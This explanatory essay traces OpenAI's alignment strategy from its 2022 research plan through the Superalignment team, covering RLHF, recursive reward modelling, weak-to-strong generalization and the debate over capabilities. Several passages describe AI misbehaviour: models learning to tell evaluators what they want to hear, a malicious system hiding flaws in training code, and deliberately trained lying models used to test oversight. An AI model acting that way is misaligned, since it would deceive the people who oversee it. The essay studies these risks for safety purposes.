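# OpenAI's alignment strategy and the entanglement of safety with capabilities

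## August 2022: OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research

OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT language models and ChatGPT, has the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and making it safe. On 24 August 2022 it published its plan for the safety part in *Our approach to alignment research*, a post by three of its researchers, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They proposed to train AI systems with human feedback, to train other AI systems to help people give that feedback, and eventually to have AI systems do most of the research on aligning AI. No AI system at the time could do most of that research, so the plan depended on AI becoming more capable, and people have argued about that dependence ever since.

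Leike led OpenAI's alignment team. According to the host's introduction to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at the AI laboratory DeepMind, where he worked on two of the methods the plan relies on. In 2023 he became co-leader of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to carry out the plan.

### Alignment and capabilities

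Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is used for. Alignment means making the system do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work directly. In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), Leike used this distinction to classify failures. A system has a capability problem if it could not have done the task, and an alignment problem if it could have done the task better than it did. For example, a computer that restarts without saving the user's file has an alignment problem, because it was able to save the file.

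In practice, misalignment is hard to tell apart from inability, because anyone who wants to show that a system is misaligned has to prove that it could have done what it failed to do. Leike gives the example of a customer service agent who doesn't answer a question. The agent may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the caller can't easily find out which.

Language models raise the same puzzle. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments instead of a story. It could do tasks like this if someone worded the request carefully enough, but it had been trained to predict the next word on a web page, where one writing assignment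 may well follow another.

Leike was most interested in how to align AI systems on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate, a version of the alignment problem that nobody had yet had to face. AI systems keep getting better, while the range of tasks that people understand stays the same.

### First pillar: human feedback

OpenAI was already using the first part of the plan. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and the company had applied it to GPT-3 to make the InstructGPT models.

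Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps, with about 40 contractors as labellers. First the labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. Then the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. Training fits the scores so that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B comes out as

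$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. In the third step, the language model answered prompts from another set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The team subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its first-step version, because training too hard for a high score produces answers that the reward model overrates.

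The results were large for the effort. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The prompts for these comparisons came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, its original training on web text. OpenAI said the whole process took under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 20,000 hours of human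 feedback.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax, and they worried about it because a high tax gives developers a reason to leave their systems unaligned. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third step.

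OpenAI also concluded that, for the kind of work its customers wanted, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than investing in larger ones. The training that made GPT-3 better aligned therefore also made it a better product. The headline result, that people preferred the aligned model to one 100 times larger, measures both alignment and product quality.

InstructGPT was far from fully aligned. When the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and gave theories that it attributed to "some experts". It usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

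Leike, Schulman and Wu thought such faults were fixable, but they did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. RLHF assumes that people can tell good work from bad. That assumption mostly held for what customers asked for in 2022, when the models weren't smarter than the people checking them. It would fail for a task like finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. When evaluators can't see what is wrong with an answer, RLHF rewards answers that merely look right, and a model may learn to tell people what they want to hear.

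### Second pillar: AI that helps people evaluate AI

The proposed remedy was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided. OpenAI's main method for this was recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues had developed at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People train a first system with ordinary feedback, on a task they can judge. That system then helps them judge the work of a second system, which helps them judge the work of a third, and so on.

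One of their examples is an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop, and a person uses this help to judge the novel. Another example, closer to what OpenAI later proposed, is a system that runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a helper reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports them accurately.

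The scheme works only if each helper's job is simpler than the job it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues also left open whether errors accumulate, with small mistakes in one system leading to larger ones in the next. They argued that if training could keep the errors within bounds, one could show by induction that the whole series is aligned, because the first system would be aligned and each aligned system would yield another.

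In OpenAI's first large trial, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues cut each book into passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise them. They then joined these summaries, trained the same model to summarise the result, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers could judge the summary of a long stretch using the summaries it was made from, without having read the book. Without that help, each data point would have cost over 50 times as much to collect.

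The summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the wider context. The method may hide some of these faults, because a labeller who sees only the shorter summaries cannot tell what they omit.

A year later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much a model's criticism helps people find flaws. Labellers received a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about it, and a summary that answered the question. They listed as many faults in the summary as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The same model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, either as well as they could or with a deliberate flaw that would be hard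 to spot.

Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but there were also more major and critical ones. In summaries written by the model, unassisted labellers found a flaw 54% of the time and assisted labellers 78%.

Saunders and colleagues used the planted flaws to check whether labellers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, since the person who had written the summary knew the right answer. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted labellers 27%. The summary writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases, 71% with assistance and 73% without.

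This is decent evidence that the help was real, but it comes from an easy case, since people could do the task unaided and still wrote better criticisms than the model did. Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), called the result surprisingly strong but acknowledged that the labellers may not have been very careful. Models were also better at recognising that a summary was poor than at pointing out the fault to a person. This gap matters for the plan, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign of it closing in larger models.

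Larger models also wrote more helpful criticisms, and only they could use criticism to improve their own summaries. Saunders and colleagues thought models had only recently become big enough to criticise realistic work. So the second pillar, like the third, got stronger as capabilities grew.

### Third pillar: AI that does the research

Leike did not expect recursive reward modelling to go on working for ever more capable systems. It only had to work for long enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. He had made the case for this in March 2022, under the name "alignment MVP". The letters stand for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning stronger systems. (The term stuck, with some drift: Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate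 alignment research?* (2025), reserves it for systems at or above the level of top human experts.)

The argument is that humanity can solve only a tiny part of all problems, and a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. If it does, researchers who try to find one directly will fail however hard they work. They could instead aim to build a system that helps people align a somewhat stronger successor, which then helps with the next one. This might eventually lead to a full solution that people would never have found alone.

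Leike then claimed that judging an idea is often easier than having one. A future language model could write a hundred alignment proposals, or a million, and researchers would only have to recognise the best. This mattered because alignment teams in 2022 had many more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. If AI systems could do the work, a company could make progress on alignment by buying compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

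Leike, Schulman and Wu adopted this reasoning in August. They wrote that no known solution to alignment would keep working indefinitely as systems improved, and that finding one would probably be very difficult. Under their plan, human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing what AI systems produced, until the systems did almost all of the intellectual work.

The plan relies heavily on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrated it with software: if a model points to a possible bug, a programmer can confirm it far more easily than find it without help. In a longer defence in December 2022, he noted that most computer scientists believe some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, and that companies assess their employees in a fraction of the time they spend working.

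His best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees independently judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree a little over 60% of the time. The reviewers clearly did better than chance, but the margin is small for a plan that relies on people to catch serious mistakes.

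Leike himself gave counterexamples. Anyone can write their own signature more easily than a stranger can verify it. Work designed to deceive is harder to judge than honest work, and he described how a malicious system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers the code uses. If reviewers are afraid to run code before checking it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

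He accepted that none of his examples proves the claim for alignment research. But if the claim is false, he argued, human research is in trouble too, because a person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. This reply seems only partly right. When researchers read a colleague's proposal, they rely on any mistakes in it being honest. Training a system to win approval selects for proposals that look good, so reviewers can't trust them in the same way.

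### What the plan needed from future models

The models of 2022 could do very little of this. Leike, Schulman and Wu named three as possible foundations for a research assistant, but said none was capable enough yet: InstructGPT, the code-writing model Codex, and WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web and quoting what it finds. Only stronger models could come up with proposals worth an expert's time, carry out the experiments, or find flaws in research that expert reviewers would miss, and the three authors did not know how long it would take to get them. They wanted to start early anyway. Leike had conceded in March that a system of this kind might speed up AI progress more than alignment, a point critics soon took up.

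OpenAI thought the plan could start before AGI. An AI system needs human-level skill only in the relevant domains to match people at alignment research, and OpenAI expected such "narrower" systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Language models seemed suitable because they had already learned a lot about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own unless someone trained or set them up to. Much of alignment research also consists of text and code, which a model can produce without free access to the internet.

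In December Leike added more reasons. Developers could remove knowledge the system didn't need, such as biology, and build it without long-term memory. The system's alignment could be imperfect, because people would throw away any result they couldn't check. A high alignment tax would also be acceptable, since the system wouldn't have to compete with other products. But he thought the job would be more dangerous than most in one respect, because its results would shape the next generation of AI systems, giving a misaligned system a route to power.

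### The limitations the authors listed

The August post ends with five limitations. Leike, Schulman and Wu said that the plan underemphasized robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and that OpenAI was underinvesting in both. They also said that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant, and that the hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with producing a good training signal, which is the focus of all three pillars.

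They also warned that aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning the models of the time, so a sudden change in how AI works could make most of the lessons of InstructGPT useless. Leike has held to a version of this view. In Transformer's much later article *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet.

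The last limitation is that the least capable system that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it is misaligned. People would then have to solve the alignment problem before they could safely use the system that was meant to help them solve it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on risks from advanced AI, tend to believe that good alignment research requires a general ability to plan towards goals, which is the same ability that makes a system dangerous. Leike replied that much weaker systems could clearly help, and that OpenAI would be able to show this by experiment. His example was an AI system that proves mathematical theorems, which nobody has to trust because a simple program can check every proof. This shows that some useful systems are safe, but a theorem prover helps only with research that people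 can state as formal mathematics. By Leike's own account, his team spent most of its time looking at data, writing code and training models. A system that could take over that work would have to be far more general, and in 2022 nobody could test how hard it would be to align.

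## 2022 to 2023: the dispute over whether the plan would speed up capabilities

OpenAI's plan could speed up AI progress in two ways. Methods that make a model do what people want also make it a better product, which attracts money and competitors. And an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other machine learning research too, so its owner could use it to build stronger AI. People argued about both possibilities, mostly on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The argument picked up in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

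### Why a company might want aligned models anyway

Leike set out the commercial side in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. There he counts any extra cost of aligning a system as an alignment tax, not only lost performance, and divides it into three:

- A performance tax is whatever the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time, compute and labellers' pay.
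- A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a pretrained model and having a version aligned enough to release.

Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and he thought OpenAI could now do it in three because it could reuse its code and data.

He prefers to measure the performance tax in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute than the unaligned one to do a task equally well, the tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

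Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might be prohibitive for a company selling models, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

The performance tax can also be negative, meaning the aligned model does better. This sometimes happens on standard tests, but Leike thought it mattered more in ordinary use. He thought most of OpenAI's customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra compute on the base model's answers.

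A negative alignment tax helps safety in one respect, because companies need no persuading to adopt a method that improves their products. It also worried the critics, because such a method has much the same commercial effect as an advance in capabilities.

Automated alignment research could be different, because a system that does it has no customers to lose. Suppose the alignment work for a new AI system would cost 1% of that system's development budget if there were no performance tax. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, so the total is

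$$1\% \times (1 + 10) = 11\%$$

of the budget. That is expensive but affordable, whereas a product with the same tax would need eleven times the compute of an untaxed competitor.

The example assumes that each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work and that the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. If the tax rises, the costs compound. Leike also suggested that a tax of 100 times might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. With the numbers above, it would not be acceptable, because the alignment work would cost about as much as the whole system.

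In principle, OpenAI could do its alignment research with a slow, heavily restricted system that nobody would buy. This would weaken the link between alignment and better products but would not remove the time-to-deployment tax. Leike wrote that if alignment fell behind capabilities, people would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which he expected to be very hard to coordinate. He concluded that work on automated alignment research should start as early as possible.

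### How much RLHF sped up the race

Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI since 2017 and led the team that Leike took over in 2021. In January 2023 he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had done it mainly because more ambitious methods, such as recursive reward modelling, use the same ingredients. He argued that someone had to build the basic version first, because most machine learning researchers he talked to when he started thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and so had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

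He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. Training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and developers had other tricks for fixing the obvious faults. Safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. As RLHF became more valuable, other people would have developed it.

Christiano also argued that holding back useful AI could backfire, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do, then suddenly realize their mistake and invest all at once. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, because only those would show the failures worth studying. On this view, an early, steady rise in investment is better than a late, abrupt one.

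In a footnote he added much later, he put a number on his own contribution. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (The two figures are at least consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.)

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

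Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it had a free, convenient chat interface and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He argued that people would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of that size, and he estimated that AI progress would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does.

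These estimates multiply guesses by other guesses, but they show that the two were much closer than they had sounded, with only weeks or a few months in dispute. The estimates also cover ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's part is smaller. Speeding up capabilities by a few weeks seems a small drawback for a method that the rest of the plan needs. ChatGPT also brought in more companies, and Habryka expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AI labs and harder to regulate. That worry is harder to express in weeks and is probably the stronger part of his case.

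Some evidence on RLHF itself came a few weeks later, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was often hostile to its users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and on that basis Habryka took the chatbot's behavior as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Habryka agreed this was plausible.

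It is also hard to say who would have developed RLHF without OpenAI's safety researchers. Christiano named John Schulman, a co-author of the August 2022 plan, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. The only other lab Habryka could think of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. This is weak evidence that RLHF was inevitable, but companies might still have adopted it once chatbots became valuable.

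Christiano offered what he considered the best argument that his own work had not mattered. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and only started working later. He had expected some of them to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have spent those years on something else and picked up RLHF when other people developed it.

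Christiano also thought that the bigger harm, if there was one, came from safety-minded people helping to train language models in the first place. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, has confirmed part of this. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's founders, which the company published, Amodei says the whole reason for scaling the models up was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another founder adds that Amodei's safety team did the scaling work, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take the team seriously. If this is right, safety research contributed to capabilities mainly by giving people a reason to build larger models, and RLHF's effect on sales was secondary.

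### "It will happen anyway"

Leike himself conceded in March 2022 that a system like the alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other machine learning researchers, so by the time an AI system could contribute much to alignment, it might also be automating machine learning research.

He answered that this would probably happen whatever OpenAI's alignment team did. He thought the main obstacle to automating machine learning research was the models' limited capabilities. If so, work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace.

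In his December 2022 defence, Leike argued that alignment might gain more from automation than capabilities would. He said that progress in machine learning comes largely from more compute, so better research matters less to it. Alignment, in his view, still has to sort out its basic concepts, and an AI system that helped with this would help alignment more than capabilities. He added that automation would let a company move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever alignment fell behind. He thought it much easier to ask for more resources than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

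Akash Wasil, a writer on AI safety, replied soon afterwards and expected the opposite. Capabilities research has clear benchmarks, so anyone can see whether a new model scores higher. AI systems are likely to be best at work where they can run many experiments quickly and check the results, and capabilities research fits that description better than the search for new concepts does. A company also has more reason to give compute to a system that earns it money.

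Wasil seems to have the stronger argument, partly because of what Leike conceded elsewhere. Leike had written that it is unclear when conceptual alignment research is making progress, and that the best available measure is whether other researchers think it is, which is a poor one. In *[Link] Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, the LessWrong discussion of his December post, he added that he was less optimistic about AI help with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and an AI system could write a persuasive manifesto that nobody manages to refute. He doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. Still, his case for alignment gaining more from automation relies on conceptual work, where people would find it hardest to check the AI's output.

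A commenter in the same discussion challenged the claim that automated machine learning research will happen anyway. If it will, the commenter argued, OpenAI's safety researchers could leave it to others and work on something specific to safety, such as interpretability. But if others would not do it well enough, then the safety researchers are adding to capabilities after all.

Leike's point about time is the best available answer. A safety team that waits until others have automated machine learning research will have a capable research system and no tested way of checking its work. Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the infrastructure for AI-assisted evaluation was still in development. Starting late could mean months of delay when that evaluation is most needed.

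This justifies only some of the work. Learning how to catch errors in AI-written research, or how to tell whether a model is hiding something it knows, takes time, and companies that only want a stronger model may not bother. But by Leike's own argument, other people will train models to write code and run experiments anyway, so a safety team gains little by joining in.

Christiano, in defending RLHF, and Leike, in his reply, both argue that other people would have done the work eventually. Even if that is true, doing it earlier can leave alignment researchers with less of the time they need. And if Leike was right that OpenAI's alignment team would not affect the pace at all, that isn't very reassuring, because capabilities research would then be speeding up at about the same time as alignment research, with far more people and money behind it.

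### Assisting research and doing it

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought Leike was conflating AI systems that assist alignment research with systems that do the research themselves. In his view, a system can assist without being dangerous, just as Google Docs does. But he shared the view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that doing good alignment research requires a dangerous ability to plan.

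Byrnes was happy for OpenAI to build assistants that made alignment researchers, say, 20% more productive, but he opposed the idea if capabilities researchers would benefit equally. He gave more weight than Leike to new concepts in machine learning, such as a successor to the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3), so he thought better research tools could greatly speed up capabilities. He also would not call a 20% improvement a plan for solving alignment. He compared it to the work of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, which had plausibly sped up alignment research by about that much without anyone describing its list of planned features as a solution to alignment.

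The distinction matters because the plan's main benefits depend on a system that does the research largely by itself. Such a system would let a company turn compute into alignment progress, whereas an assistant would leave the shortage of human researchers in place. Yet Leike's reassurances about safety were mostly about weaker systems. Byrnes thought nobody should rely much on AI that could really do alignment research, so that doubling the number of chips would almost double the progress, because he expected it to arrive too late.

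Leike replied that it may depend on what counts as planning. His theorem prover, if trained by reinforcement learning, would plan in some sense, but only as far as the end of the current proof. He thought it would matter a lot how long a system works on a task in training before it is scored. He also expected to be able to test both the system's behaviour and the reward model used to train it.

One of Byrnes's worries remains. Systems that plan well will probably do better research, so a team building a research system would have a daily incentive to improve its planning. The alignment team could then produce the capability that most worried Byrnes while noticing only that its tool was improving.

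### Whether a company could hold back its own tools

The plan also depends on OpenAI using its AI systems that do research mainly for alignment, and on it ceasing to build stronger ones when necessary. Wasil thought OpenAI had said too little about either. By his count, it employed about 100 people who worked mainly on capabilities and 30 who worked mainly on alignment. If an AI assistant tripled everyone's output and the company kept that balance, it would do the equivalent of 300 people's work on capabilities and 90 people's on alignment, and stronger systems would arrive sooner.

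He wanted OpenAI to say in advance who would decide whether to build the next model, by what process, and what would happen if a less careful competitor was close behind. He also described how the plan could become an excuse for building larger models. Suppose a model doubles the speed of alignment research, and a slightly larger one looks likely to make it ten times faster. Every earlier model has been safe, and the current one finds no serious problem with building the larger one. A well-meaning researcher could then argue for building it on safety grounds, and could repeat the argument for every later model.

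*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a March 2023 LessWrong post by Raemon, explains why stopping would be difficult even for a company that intended to stop. A manager who pauses a project has to leave people idle, find them other work or let them carry on unsupervised. Staff who don't know what a pause would involve may fear for their jobs and resist it. Capabilities researchers who disagree can take what they know to another company. The warning signs may also be subtle, and people are bad at noticing facts that would force them to abandon a major plan.

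Raemon's evidence from other industries is thin but suggestive. A group of hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety incidents after eight years of work on its culture and management, though Raemon wasn't sure whether to believe the report. A former employee of a biology laboratory told Raemon that staff there generally did as little for safety as they could get away with. Hospitals get clear feedback because everyone can see when a patient dies. AI companies would have to become at least as reliable without such feedback, and perhaps in less than eight years, since Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Raemon thought the companies had to make reliability one of their top three priorities, but that their leaders ranked it closer to seventh.

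Leike's rule for when to stop was that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, however well previous ones behaved. The rule left open who at OpenAI could enforce it against colleagues who had a product to ship. He clearly saw the difficulty, since he expected a pause to be very hard to coordinate and preferred to ask for compute instead.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and, as Leike told AXRP, committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called this a meaningful commitment but remained deeply sceptical of the plan, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder. The team's goal was an automated researcher about as good as a human expert, which in Byrnes's terms means a system that does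 the research. Alignment and capabilities research share so much daily work that such a system would very likely be good at capabilities research too, and the rest of OpenAI would have strong reason to want copies of it.

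## July 2023 to May 2024: the Superalignment team, its compute and Leike's resignation

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, the company said the team would first build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems step by step. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. They would count the problem as solved only if they could also convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it was.

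Leike explained the schedule to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. The team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. That left a year to align superintelligence. The schedule assumed that other people would supply a smart enough model, and Leike was sure they would. His team had tried many ways of using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research, but it wasn't smart enough to be much use.

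The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted it would ever pass 100. He wanted AI systems to take over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, because a team whose people do only 1% of the work can get about 100 times as much done. He expected the wider field to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments. His team would concentrate on automating the rest, which was deciding which experiments would help alignment and what to do next.

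This partly answers the complaint that safety researchers would be doing capabilities work themselves, though capabilities researchers also have to choose their next experiment. Leike now argued that alignment would gain more even if both fields got equal help, because far fewer people work on it. That requires a further assumption, such as that capabilities researchers have already found most of their easy improvements. Without one, making both fields ten times as productive would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

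### Training, validation and stress tests

The first of the method's three steps was to find a way to train the automated researcher on work that people can't easily judge. This included scalable oversight, as in the 2022 plan, and newer research on generalization, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that nobody has supervised. Leike had hoped to avoid relying on generalization to unfamiliar kinds of task because researchers understood it so poorly. Sutskever kept raising the question, and Leike came to think they could study it by experiment.

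The second step was to validate the trained system with checks that had played no part in its training, so that it could not simply have learned to pass them. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 does. Leike said the explanations generally weren't very good, but he liked the approach because OpenAI could do more of it by adding compute.

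Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests caught them. Leike wanted to train a model to lie consistently for a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. It would be reassuring if the model needed a lot of help from the researchers to get past their tests.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023 the team published its main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People who supervise a superhuman model will be less capable than the model, but nobody could yet study that situation directly, so the paper used a small model as a stand-in for the human.

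They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, to see the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

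where each term is a model's score on the task. Suppose the small model gets 60% right, the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers, and it gets 75% right after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is then 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of zero means that the large model did no better than its supervisor.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The large models nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

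- On 22 standard language tests, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.
- On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could pass 40% when the two models were close in size. Larger students recovered less of the gap.
- On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

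Simple additions to the training improved the results. On the language tests, Burns and colleagues rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the labels. This raised the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they improved results by training two models of intermediate size in between, each labelling data for the next. This method brought only small gains on the language tests and none on predicting preferences. PGR on preferences rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when they first trained the large model on the conversations without the human ratings.

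The weakest result, on predicting human preferences, matters most for alignment because RLHF depends on a reward model that makes those predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. They also gave two reasons why their experiments might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to copy human mistakes more readily than the large models in the experiments copied a small model's mistakes. The large models' pretraining data also included human-level answers to many of the tasks, but no one can write superhuman answers to include in a future model's data.

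When the gap between the two models was large, the student already tended to copy its supervisor's errors, and it often got better at first and then worse as it learned them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, supports this concern. It derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor has to be fairly good to begin with and that the student should not train on its labels for too long.

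The paper also shows how hard it is to separate safety from capabilities. Its aim is to get a strong model to use what it already knows, which counts as alignment by Leike's 2022 definition. If the method worked on superhuman models, people could use it to train reliable reward models or detectors of dangerous behaviour. But PGR measures accuracy, which a company can also sell. Burns and colleagues listed it as an advantage that success would make current models easier to align. The method is useful for almost any product because it lets a developer use cheap or unreliable labels to get closer to the limit of what the large model can do, though it doesn't raise that limit.

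### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on aligning superintelligence. Leike told Filan that the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI already had plus everything it had ordered. He thought the commitment might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. He said a much larger share would have been hard to believe, because OpenAI also needed compute to train its most advanced models.

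The promise was vague about timing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune (Kahn, 2024), cites one person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

It was also a promise about a fixed amount, while OpenAI's total was growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year and that the company's total doubled every year. Alignment's share of the total would then be:

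| Year | Company total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

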